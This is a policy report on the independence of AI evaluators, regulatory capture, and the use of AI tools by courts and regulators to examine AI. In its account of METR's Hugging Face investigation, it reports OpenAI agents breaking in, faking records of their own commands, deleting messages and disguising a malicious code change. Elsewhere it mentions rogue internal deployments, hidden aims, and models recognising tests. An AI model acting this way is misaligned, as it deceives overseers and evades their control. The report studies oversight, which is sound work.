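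People often move among AI developers, evaluators and the funders of safety work. Joe Carlsmith led a research team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, and announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluators. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. These examples don't show that moving changes anyone's judgment, and a former employee may also know where a company's problems are likely to be.

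In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts on American AI policy how companies influence it. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 influence over academics, and 9 the management of information. Seven described officials deferring to the industry's status, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others.

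The interviews are reasonable evidence that companies try to influence policy. They are much weaker evidence that policy has moved away from the public interest, because they show how many experts raised each channel of influence, not how often it worked. The experts' fears also differ from Stigler's example, in which established airlines gained from strict rules that kept competitors out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which takes a more sceptical position, similarly argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades. It adds that other groups could also capture an AI regulator, including lawyers, teachers and doctors whose work AI threatens.

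Advisers can also be vulnerable to capture. Von Knebel describes the EU's expert group on AI ethics, whose 52 members included only four ethicists. The group dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and industry representatives preferred what they called a "positive vision". This comes closer to passing Carpenter and Moss's test, since there was an identifiable change and people who wanted it. But any capture had limited effect, because the guidelines weren't binding and the EU's AI Act later banned some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring.

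### When the prospect of a job matters

An official who hopes to work in the industry might go easy on it or might be strict to look competent, and researchers have found both behaviors.

DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Their results mostly fitted the idea that lawyers who wanted private jobs showed off their skill by enforcing the law aggressively, though there were exceptions. Von Knebel mentions other research in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average.

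Other studies point the opposite way. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents tended to be lower quality. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that analysts at credit rating agencies inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join. Von Knebel also cites evidence that regulatory commissioners who later went into industry became more favourable to it in their last year in office.

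These findings may differ because the groups had different prospective employers. The securities lawyers often moved to law firms, which want people who know how to win cases. The patent examiners and credit analysts were directly judging their future employers, who gained financially from favourable decisions. AI evaluators are more like the second group, because the few companies they examine are also among the most likely to hire them. A company may well value an evaluator who finds a subtle flaw in its monitoring, but it has less reason to reward one who concludes that it shouldn't have released its model.

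### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is useful but not entirely reassuring.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described staff who were afraid to speak up and too deferential to the banks. One employee recalled seeing capture begin within three weeks of starting the job.

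Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and later said her superiors had pressed her to soften that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after about seven months. She had secretly recorded many of the conversations, and ProPublica and *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. The New York Fed said it dismissed her over her performance, and a court threw out her lawsuit, so the reason remains disputed. The pressure she described came from other supervisors rather than the bank, as one would expect if a whole team had gradually adopted the bank's outlook.

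*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) examines what happened when an American bank regulator closed some of its local offices. The banks those offices had supervised took on more debt relative to their capital and became more likely to fail. Local supervisors may have been friendlier with the bankers, but they were evidently still restraining them, so the risk of capture doesn't by itself mean that examiners should stay away.

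Embedded AI evaluators, such as the six METR staff at Anthropic, face the same trade-off. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that placing auditors alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, said that auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. These are predictions, and nobody has yet measured whether AI evaluators become more lenient the longer they stay. The banking evidence suggests that embedded evaluators could still be worth having even if they became friendlier with the staff.

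### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of an aircraft maker's employees certify parts of its aircraft on the agency's behalf, partly because the agency lacks the staff to do all the work itself. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that it would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do so.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that four Boeing employees with duties to the FAA knew that a pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. None of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding Boeing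 employees with such duties said they had perceived undue pressure.

Von Knebel presents the case as capture and says that Boeing had lobbied for self-certification for decades. That is part of the story, but more than one thing went wrong:

- Boeing withheld information. In 2021 it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Even a completely independent agency would have had trouble judging a system whose description was false.
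- The FAA depended on Boeing. It had delegated so much of the work that its own engineers never had a full picture of how MCAS had changed.
- The FAA's managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. The committee found this in other safety disputes, and it is the best evidence of capture in the case.

More inspectors would have made the FAA less dependent on the companies it regulates, but managers could still have overruled them. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and by creating penalties for companies that interfere with those employees. People who test frontier models for their developers generally have no comparable duty to a government agency.

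### The dispute over METR

The public relies on METR's judgment of Anthropic, though METR has no regulatory power that a company could capture. In September 2026, Gyges argued that METR isn't meaningfully independent.

The most serious part of the argument concerns social ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges says the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have a conflict of interest.

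Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that everyone expected Coefficient Giving's money to reach METR but admits having no proof. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* (Wise, 2026) covers a similar accusation by the writer Kevin Bass and reports that METR denies taking Anthropic's money.

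METR does have rules against the most direct conflicts of interest. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier developers' employees. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so the RAND grant, if it was part of that, made up about a seventh, and METR could probably survive without it. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with the top AI companies, whereas Gyges describes METR's staff as drawing "non-profit salaries". Higher pay makes a job offer from a developer less tempting, though shares in a successful AI company can be worth far more than a salary.

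Free use of models is a harder question. Developers give METR free tokens, which are the units of text they charge customers to process. Gyges estimates that these tokens are worth millions of dollars. Some free use is unavoidable and raises little concern, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, and would have to pay for them if a developer stopped providing them for free. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR would come closer to that standard if it paid for the tokens it uses in general research.

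Gyges's objection about staffing is true but has little to do with capture. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. A small team can look at only a few questions at once, so it can miss things without being biased.

The ties give METR reasons to be lenient, and the best evidence on whether it has been comes from METR itself. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models. Until a company approved its own information for release, it could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships affected this arrangement and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

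Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, provided METR would also leave out weak claims that flattered a company. Avoiding comparisons between companies does more harm, because a regulator with one inspection team would want to know which company to visit first.

In the same report, METR still judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR also later criticized Anthropic's risk reports, which would be hard to explain if it were simply protecting the company.

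Critical findings don't fully rule out capture, because an evaluator could criticise a company's methods and still be too lenient in its overall verdict. METR's repeated agreement with Anthropic that the risk was low would fit that pattern, but honest agreement would explain it just as well. Capture is unproven under Carpenter and Moss's test, because METR says that what it publishes has shifted slightly, but there is little evidence that Anthropic worked to cause the shift. METR clearly does depend on the companies' goodwill.

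METR lists the UK's AISI as both a partner and a funder, so AISI would be a less independent second reviewer of METR's evidence than it first appears.

METR's funding isn't unusual. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, more than $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. It also supports Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, with a $36 million grant. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Even if donors don't dictate findings, evaluators who share a funder whose wealth depends on AI companies are less independent of one another than they look, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

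### What safeguards cost in expertise

METR contributed to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that the standard is lenient about ties to family and friends, and that it lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Asking about these ties would lose almost no expertise, since an evaluator can disclose a job offer and keep working, but banning everyone who has one would lose far more because so few people can do the work.

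**Rotation** moves examiners before they get too comfortable with the firms they examine. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors examined in turn, on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers found no sign that hopes of a banking job explained the state supervisors' leniency, which seemed to stem more from concern for the local economy and, to some extent, from resources. Alternating supervisors can therefore reveal leniency even when its cause is unknown.

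Rotation takes up evaluators' time because they must learn each new developer's systems. If this takes three months, moving every year uses a quarter of their time, while moving every three years uses about 8%. Evaluators who move from one developer to its competitor also take secrets with them, so developers may share less. A sensible compromise would be to replace a third of the team each year, so that it always includes both people who know the systems and newcomers who don't yet know the developer's staff.

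**Cooling-off periods** stop people from moving straight between an overseer and a company. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined. Von Knebel warns that such rules can put off talented recruits by limiting their later careers. The rule limits careers less if it covers only the company the evaluator examined. An evaluator leaving a team at Anthropic could then still join OpenAI, a university or a regulator. An overseer could also pay people while they wait. Paying 20 evaluators a year $300,000 each would cost $6 million, which is small compared with what METR raised in six months.

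A bar on examining a former employer has a bigger drawback, because a recent employee often understands the company's systems best. One solution is to let that person advise the team on where to look, while someone else writes the conclusions. Former employees should still give up their shares. Apollo Research already excludes anyone from evaluations in which they have a financial interest. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, its former employees can sell their shares fairly easily.

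**Pooled funding** probably sacrifices the least expertise of the three, because the same evaluators can do the work with someone else paying. Apollo generally charges the companies it evaluates market rates but refuses any payment that depends on the result. This removes the crudest incentive to please a client, but the hope of another contract remains, and the Gujarat pollution experiment is a good reason to worry about that. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. A levy on every large developer could pay for evaluations whatever their findings. But the people running the fund would need enough expertise to recognise good evaluators, and they might lose those evaluators to the companies if they could offer only civil service salaries.

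Information capture needs different safeguards. According to von Knebel, two Peruvian regulators publish a table of the comments they receive on a proposed rule, with the reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Canada's energy regulator helps pay for non-industry groups to prepare evidence. An AI regulator could use similar funding to hire someone to read a developer's 40,000 pages on the public's behalf.

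Pooled funding wouldn't protect an evaluator from losing access after a harsh report, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't either. A legal duty for developers to admit whichever qualified team the fund chose could let an evaluator publish a damaging finding without losing access the next year.

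## Courts and regulators that use AI to examine AI

A language model could read 40,000 pages of a developer's documents in a day, while a person might need months. Courts, regulators and evaluators already use AI to sort documents and logs, to test other models and, more rarely, to help them reach a judgment. Sorting requires the least trust, because someone can open a document and check whether the tool sorted it correctly. A court or regulator that asks a model whether a developer's safety argument is sound has no independent answer to check the model's against.

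### Sorting documents and logs

Financial supervisors have used AI tools for several years. Staff at the European Central Bank use a program called Athena to search and classify documents about banks. Another program, Heimdall, flags possible problems in questionnaires from banks' nominees for senior posts. Supervisors can check a flag by reading the questionnaire, but checking flags does not reveal problems that Heimdall missed.

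An AI tool can sort only records that exist. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the US attorney general issued a memo telling federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI systems did. The memo doesn't require companies to keep any particular records. It mentions arrangements under which an AI supplier stores no prompts or outputs, which could leave an investigator with very little to screen.

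A court, regulator or plaintiff also needs permission to run a developer's records through an AI tool. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case in which a defendant without a lawyer gave an OpenAI agent access to Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files stayed on his own drive. On 2 December a magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files, so he had broken the court's protective order by not first certifying certain safeguards in writing. Someone who obtains an AI developer's records under a similar order will face the same restriction.

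### What METR's analysis agents missed

The most detailed public example of AI sorting evidence about AI is METR's August 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

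The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. The investigators ran twelve sweeps through the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. Sol listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5, and other agents then followed up on its findings.

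The results were useful but unreliable:

- Some of the attacking agents had learned to fake records of their own commands. An early sweep for deception missed this. A later sweep for tampering led to at least 96 cases, but overlooked several others, including one by the agent that had started the message board.
- The investigators tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, using an early set of about 285 transcripts. They found three of the authors. OpenAI later searched the same set more thoroughly and found six.
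- One attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a label that made it look like a routine diagnostic. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent thought the first might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

Wijk and colleagues found no specific sign that Sol was lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They tried to check its work by reading samples, but the analysis came to well over a thousand pages and the excerpts made little sense out of context. They didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps, including the one on evading security checks.

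The tool did better where the investigators could check the answer. With the full set of transcripts, it traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. A method for estimating when each action took place was typically off by about 12 seconds when tested against known times. The investigators had no known answers to test against for deception, the subject on which a forum would most want help.

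Wijk and colleagues thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Both judgments seem right. Using agents let the investigators cover nearly all of the material, though less reliably than if they had carefully read a tiny part of it themselves.

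### Screening 10,000 logs

A tool can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a regulator has 10,000 logs from a developer's internal agents, and 50 of them (0.5%) show a serious problem. The regulator's tool catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

The tool flags 45 of the 50 logs that show a real problem. It also flags 5% of the 9,950 harmless logs, or about 498. The regulator therefore has about 543 flagged logs, of which about 8% show a real problem.

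Most of the tool's flags are false alarms because harmless logs are so common. If half the logs were problematic, 95% of its flags would be right. METR's search for agents that had attacked Hugging Face was closer to this easier case, because about 700 agents in its transcripts had done so. A regulator looking for rare misconduct in ordinary logs won't have that advantage.

Someone then has to read the 543 flagged logs, which takes one person almost seven weeks at half an hour each. Eleven out of every twelve will turn out to be harmless, so the reader may well start to dismiss them too quickly. An official who skipped this step and reported "543 incidents" would falsely accuse the developer in about 498 cases.

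The other five problem logs are among the 9,457 that the tool didn't flag. If staff read a random 500 of these, they have about a 24% chance of finding at least one of the five. They would have to read about 4,260 for a 95% chance. A sample can show that a tool is missing a great many problems, but it can't practically guarantee that nothing serious is left.

A second tool helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the table, the two tools are assumed to be equally accurate, and a log goes to a human reader only if both flag it.

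| Tools | Problem logs caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| Two tools with unrelated errors | about 41 | 25 | 62% |
| Two tools with identical errors | 45 | 498 | 8% |

Reading only the logs that two tools with unrelated errors both flag would cut the reading from seven weeks to about four days, but would miss about four more problem logs. If missing a problem is worse than wasting time, the regulator could instead read every log that either tool flags. That would catch 49 or 50 of the problem logs, but would nearly double the original seven weeks of reading.

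### Running tests on a model

Government institutes also use AI to run tests. When AISI checked whether models would sabotage safety research, it built its tests on Petri, a tool that Anthropic had released in October 2025. In Petri, one model simulates the users and environment of the model being tested, and another scores what happened. AISI was therefore using a tool from a company whose models it was testing. Petri's code is public and AISI has the skill to read and change it, which makes this less worrying. A court or a small regulator might have to use the tool without checking or changing it.

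When an automated test finds dangerous behavior, the finding is fairly easy to confirm. If an auditing agent gets a model to write a working attack, a specialist can run the attack on an isolated computer. It is much harder to interpret a test that finds no dangerous behavior, since the agent may have missed it.

In July 2025, Anthropic tested auditing agents on a model that it had deliberately trained to have a hidden aim. An agent working alone identified the aim in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. Today's agents are probably much better, but a forum should ask for an agent's detection rate before it treats "our agent found nothing" as good news. Simulated surroundings can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. In AISI's replay of the July attack, GPT-6 Astra nearly always recognised that the responses it received were fabricated.

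### Asking a model for its judgment

Some companies now sell automated judgment. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Forum AI, interviews specialists about how they assess AI models' answers, turns the interviews into written standards, and adjusts an AI judge until it applies the standards much as the specialists do. They tried the method on AI models' answers about the news.

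The judge scored 0.81 and 0.97 on two measures of source quality, and 0.86 on neutrality. These are F1 scores, which measure agreement with the specialists' consensus on a scale from 0 to 1 and fall if the judge misses things or raises false alarms. Frontier models without this preparation did substantially worse on every measure of source quality. This is a good reason not to assume a general-purpose chatbot can replace a specialist, though the evidence comes from a company that sells an alternative to such chatbots.

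The method needs specialists who mostly agree about what makes a good answer, and specialists may not agree enough about whether a developer's safety tests were adequate. A forum could also easily misread the score. The screening tool described above would get an F1 of 0.92 on a test set in which half the logs were problematic, but only 0.15 on the regulator's real logs. Before relying on a supplier's accuracy figure, an official should ask how common the problem was in the supplier's test set.

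Judges have mostly consulted models about language. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He asked ChatGPT and a Google model, and argued in a separate opinion that such models might help courts find the ordinary meaning of words. In a robbery case later that year, he asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means, and got answers that varied in wording but broadly agreed.

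Asking what a word ordinarily means is one of the better uses for a language model, since developers train models on enormous amounts of ordinary writing. It would be much riskier in a case about an AI company. Suppose a case against Anthropic depended on what counts as using a model "extensively" inside the company, which California's and New York's laws leave undefined. A judge who asked Claude would be consulting the defendant's product. Even if the judge used another company's model, the parties couldn't cross-examine it and might not learn how the judge had phrased the question.

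### Withdrawn rulings and the courts' guidance

In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions* traces the errors to staff who had used AI. Wingate said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to summarise information in the case file, and that the court had published an early draft by mistake. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error Ridden Rulings*, Neals's ruling included quotations that didn't appear in the decisions it cited, and described courts as refusing to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed.

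The judges have since tightened their procedures. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each case the draft cites. Neals has banned clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI.

These checks suit the errors they are meant to catch, such as false quotations, which anyone can find by looking up the case. But if a judge used an AI tool that wrongly rated 400 tests as enough to support a claim in a risk report, a printed copy of the report wouldn't reveal the mistake, and the litigant best able to spot it might be the developer that benefited from it.

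The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025 that allows judges to use and experiment with AI. It urges them to check AI output and, where appropriate, disclose their use of it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* adds that judges remain accountable for all work they do with AI, and that the courts declined to share the guidance. That refusal is awkward because courts may have to decide how open AI developers should be. Misuse of AI tools was still a concern in September 2026, when it was among the hottest topics at a major meeting of judiciary leaders, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

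### Proposed Rule 707

The guidance covers judges' own use of AI, whereas proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 concerns AI output that one side wants to use at trial. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains the gap the rule is meant to fill. If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, the judge can examine the tool's reliability under the ordinary test for expert evidence. That test doesn't clearly apply if the witness merely ran a facial recognition program and doesn't know how it works.

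The judiciary published a draft rule on AI evidence in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Evidence Rules Agenda Book*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department thought that existing rules covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative problem (Williams, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, 2026).

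The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but didn't recommend adopting it. Under the new version:

- The side offering AI output must show that it would help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case.
- It must ordinarily bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances the judge can accept other proof.
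- It must give the other side reasonable notice.

A claimant who wanted to show a jury the regulator's list of 543 flagged logs would then normally need an expert, who would have to explain that 92% of the flags were wrong. This would protect against misleading evidence, but it would also add to the costs of claimants, who already struggle to find and pay experts when they sue AI developers. The exception for other proof, such as independent tests of the tool, would help claimants if judges were willing to use it.

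No version of the rule will take effect soon. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would not take effect for more than three years. The committee wanted to study a survey of nearly 1,000 judges, according to *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026). It also planned an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes. By the autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

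### When the tool comes from the developer

METR's investigators used OpenAI's model to examine OpenAI's agents, with about $400,000 of free credits from the company. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million and removed filters that had been blocking their analysis of the hacking. A less cooperative company could have greatly slowed the investigation without refusing anything.

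There was probably no easy alternative. The transcripts contained the models' unedited reasoning, which OpenAI treats as valuable intellectual property and is unlikely to have wanted to send to a competitor's model. A forum could run a model with published weights itself, but it would need the computers and people who knew how to use them.

A model could be a poor judge of its developer's other models even if the developer hadn't tampered with it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) describes models that rated their own writing above other writing that people thought equally good. Training models to recognise their own writing better strengthened this preference. The study used older models such as GPT-4, and rating summaries is very different from investigating a break-in. Sol's charitable reading of the attacking agents may have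 had a similar cause, or it may have come from reading millions of words written from the attackers' point of view.

Using another company's model gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies. Real pairs of tools will therefore fall somewhere between the two lower rows of the screening table, and a forum can't assume that its pair matches the better row.

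### How a forum could check its tool

A court or regulator that can't judge a developer's tests may be equally unable to judge the AI tool it uses to examine them. But it can test the tool in ways that it can't test a human expert, who might refuse to repeat the work or charge for another month of it. It can run the tool twice on the same logs, or change one detail and see whether the answer changes.

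The best test is to plant problems and count how many the tool finds. If a specialist hides 100 doctored logs among real ones and the tool catches 90, its true detection rate for problems of that kind is probably between 83% and 95%. If it catches nine of only ten planted logs, the range is roughly 60% to 98%, too wide to be much use. An official can understand this result without understanding the tool. Specialists can plant only problems they have thought of, as with flaws planted to test human auditors. Wijk and colleagues think their search for tampering missed some faked commands mostly because the faking was complex and ran in the background. A test that planted only simple fakes would have overstated how well the search worked.

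Publishing the prompts would let other specialists check whether an evaluator had asked leading questions or left something out. Wijk and colleagues say that different prompts improved their results somewhat. Their report omits the prompts, as Cotra acknowledges, but outsiders would also have needed the transcripts to repeat the work. A developer could also use published prompts to train models whose logs didn't trigger the tool. Forum AI deals with a similar problem by publishing its standards but keeping its test questions private. An evaluator could give its prompts to a second reviewer immediately and publish them once it had stopped using them.

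People still need to read some of the logs themselves. They should read every flagged log that could lead to a penalty, plus a random sample of those the tool cleared, and write down their own view of each log before looking at the tool's explanation. Otherwise they may adopt the tool's interpretation, as METR's investigators feared they had done with some of Sol's anecdotes.

A developer that contests a regulator's decision will ask how the regulator's AI tool works, how often it is wrong and why it flagged a particular log. The developer's engineers will understand the answers better than the regulator's lawyers do. The regulator's position is much stronger if an official has read the 45 logs that showed real problems and can explain to a court what happened in each one.

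## Whether the gap grows as AI systems become more capable

An official who has read 45 logs can defend a finding about this year's agents, but next year's agents may leave logs that nobody on the regulator's staff can follow. The argument that developers will keep pulling ahead of the bodies that judge them runs as follows:

1. Developers learn more with each system they build.
2. Forums' own ability to judge AI grows more slowly.
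3. Disclosure and intermediaries don't make up the difference.
4. So the gap between developers and forums grows.

The answer depends largely on what counts as the gap. If companies publish less, the gap in access grows, and if they spend more, their advantage in resources grows. Neither change proves that the expertise asymmetry is growing, because an oversight body that had all the records might still be able to judge them as well as before.

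### What developers learn and what they publish

Every experiment on a model uses computing power, so a developer's computing power is a rough guide to how much it can learn. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) at the end of 2023 and about 1.74 million two years later, a 17-fold increase. In 2025, roughly half of its computing power went to research and training, and the rest to serving customers. Few universities or governments do comparable work. Industry produced more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of the field.

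A developer that runs more experiments almost certainly learns more about how to build better models, but it may learn much less about what a forum wants to know, such as whether a model would help an attacker.

Outsiders can learn from these experiments if companies share the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, tests and users. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

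These averages are hard to compare. In 2024 the researchers started asking companies to submit their own reports, which led each company to disclose new information on about 17 of the 100 points. In 2025 they changed the scoring criteria and added xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which lowered the average. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about several of their largest systems, such as the size of the training data. Fudan University, summarising the same survey, reports that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code.

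This is good evidence that the access gap grew in 2025. That gap could eventually widen the expertise asymmetry too, because researchers who can't see how companies train the best models will find it harder to learn how to judge them. But the latest scores date from December 2025, before California's disclosure law took effect and before Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host outside evaluators. Since then, a few evaluators have been able to see much more, even if the public hasn't.

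### What public testers can spend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff. Its parent department, DSIT, had planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, so its budget would have shrunk while the models improved. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, after the summer's security incidents. Spread evenly over the four years to 2029–30, that would raise the budget to £90 million a year.

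The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has much less funding. IFP, a think tank, put the center's funding at about $15 million for fiscal year 2026 and estimated that even a minimal version would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), from the center's parent agency, NIST, lists $857 million for the agency's laboratories in 2025 and a request for only $729 million in 2027.

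Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. That is about 400 times AISI's yearly budget, even with the new money. The ratio makes AISI look weaker than it is, because testing a model costs far less than developing one. Britain's public capacity for testing frontier models has also grown quickly from almost nothing in 2023.

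A government with enough money could probably still get the AI chips it needed. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the top developers don't yet use most of the world's AI computing power. It also warned that their share could grow a lot within a few years.

A public tester's expertise helps a court or legislature only if its findings reach them. US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials in June about reports that the American center had received orders to stop publishing its results. If the reports were right, Congress could no longer use expertise that the government already had.

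Forums' budgets therefore grow more slowly than developers' budgets, but it is less certain that their skill does, since a tester can judge a particular claim without matching the developer's budget.

### Tests that models recognise

Disclosure helps outsiders most when companies report results on the same tests, but they seldom do so for safety. AI News reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was the only leading model released with results on more than two of the safety and fairness benchmarks that Stanford tracks. Oversight bodies therefore depend on evaluators, whose tests may become less reliable as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

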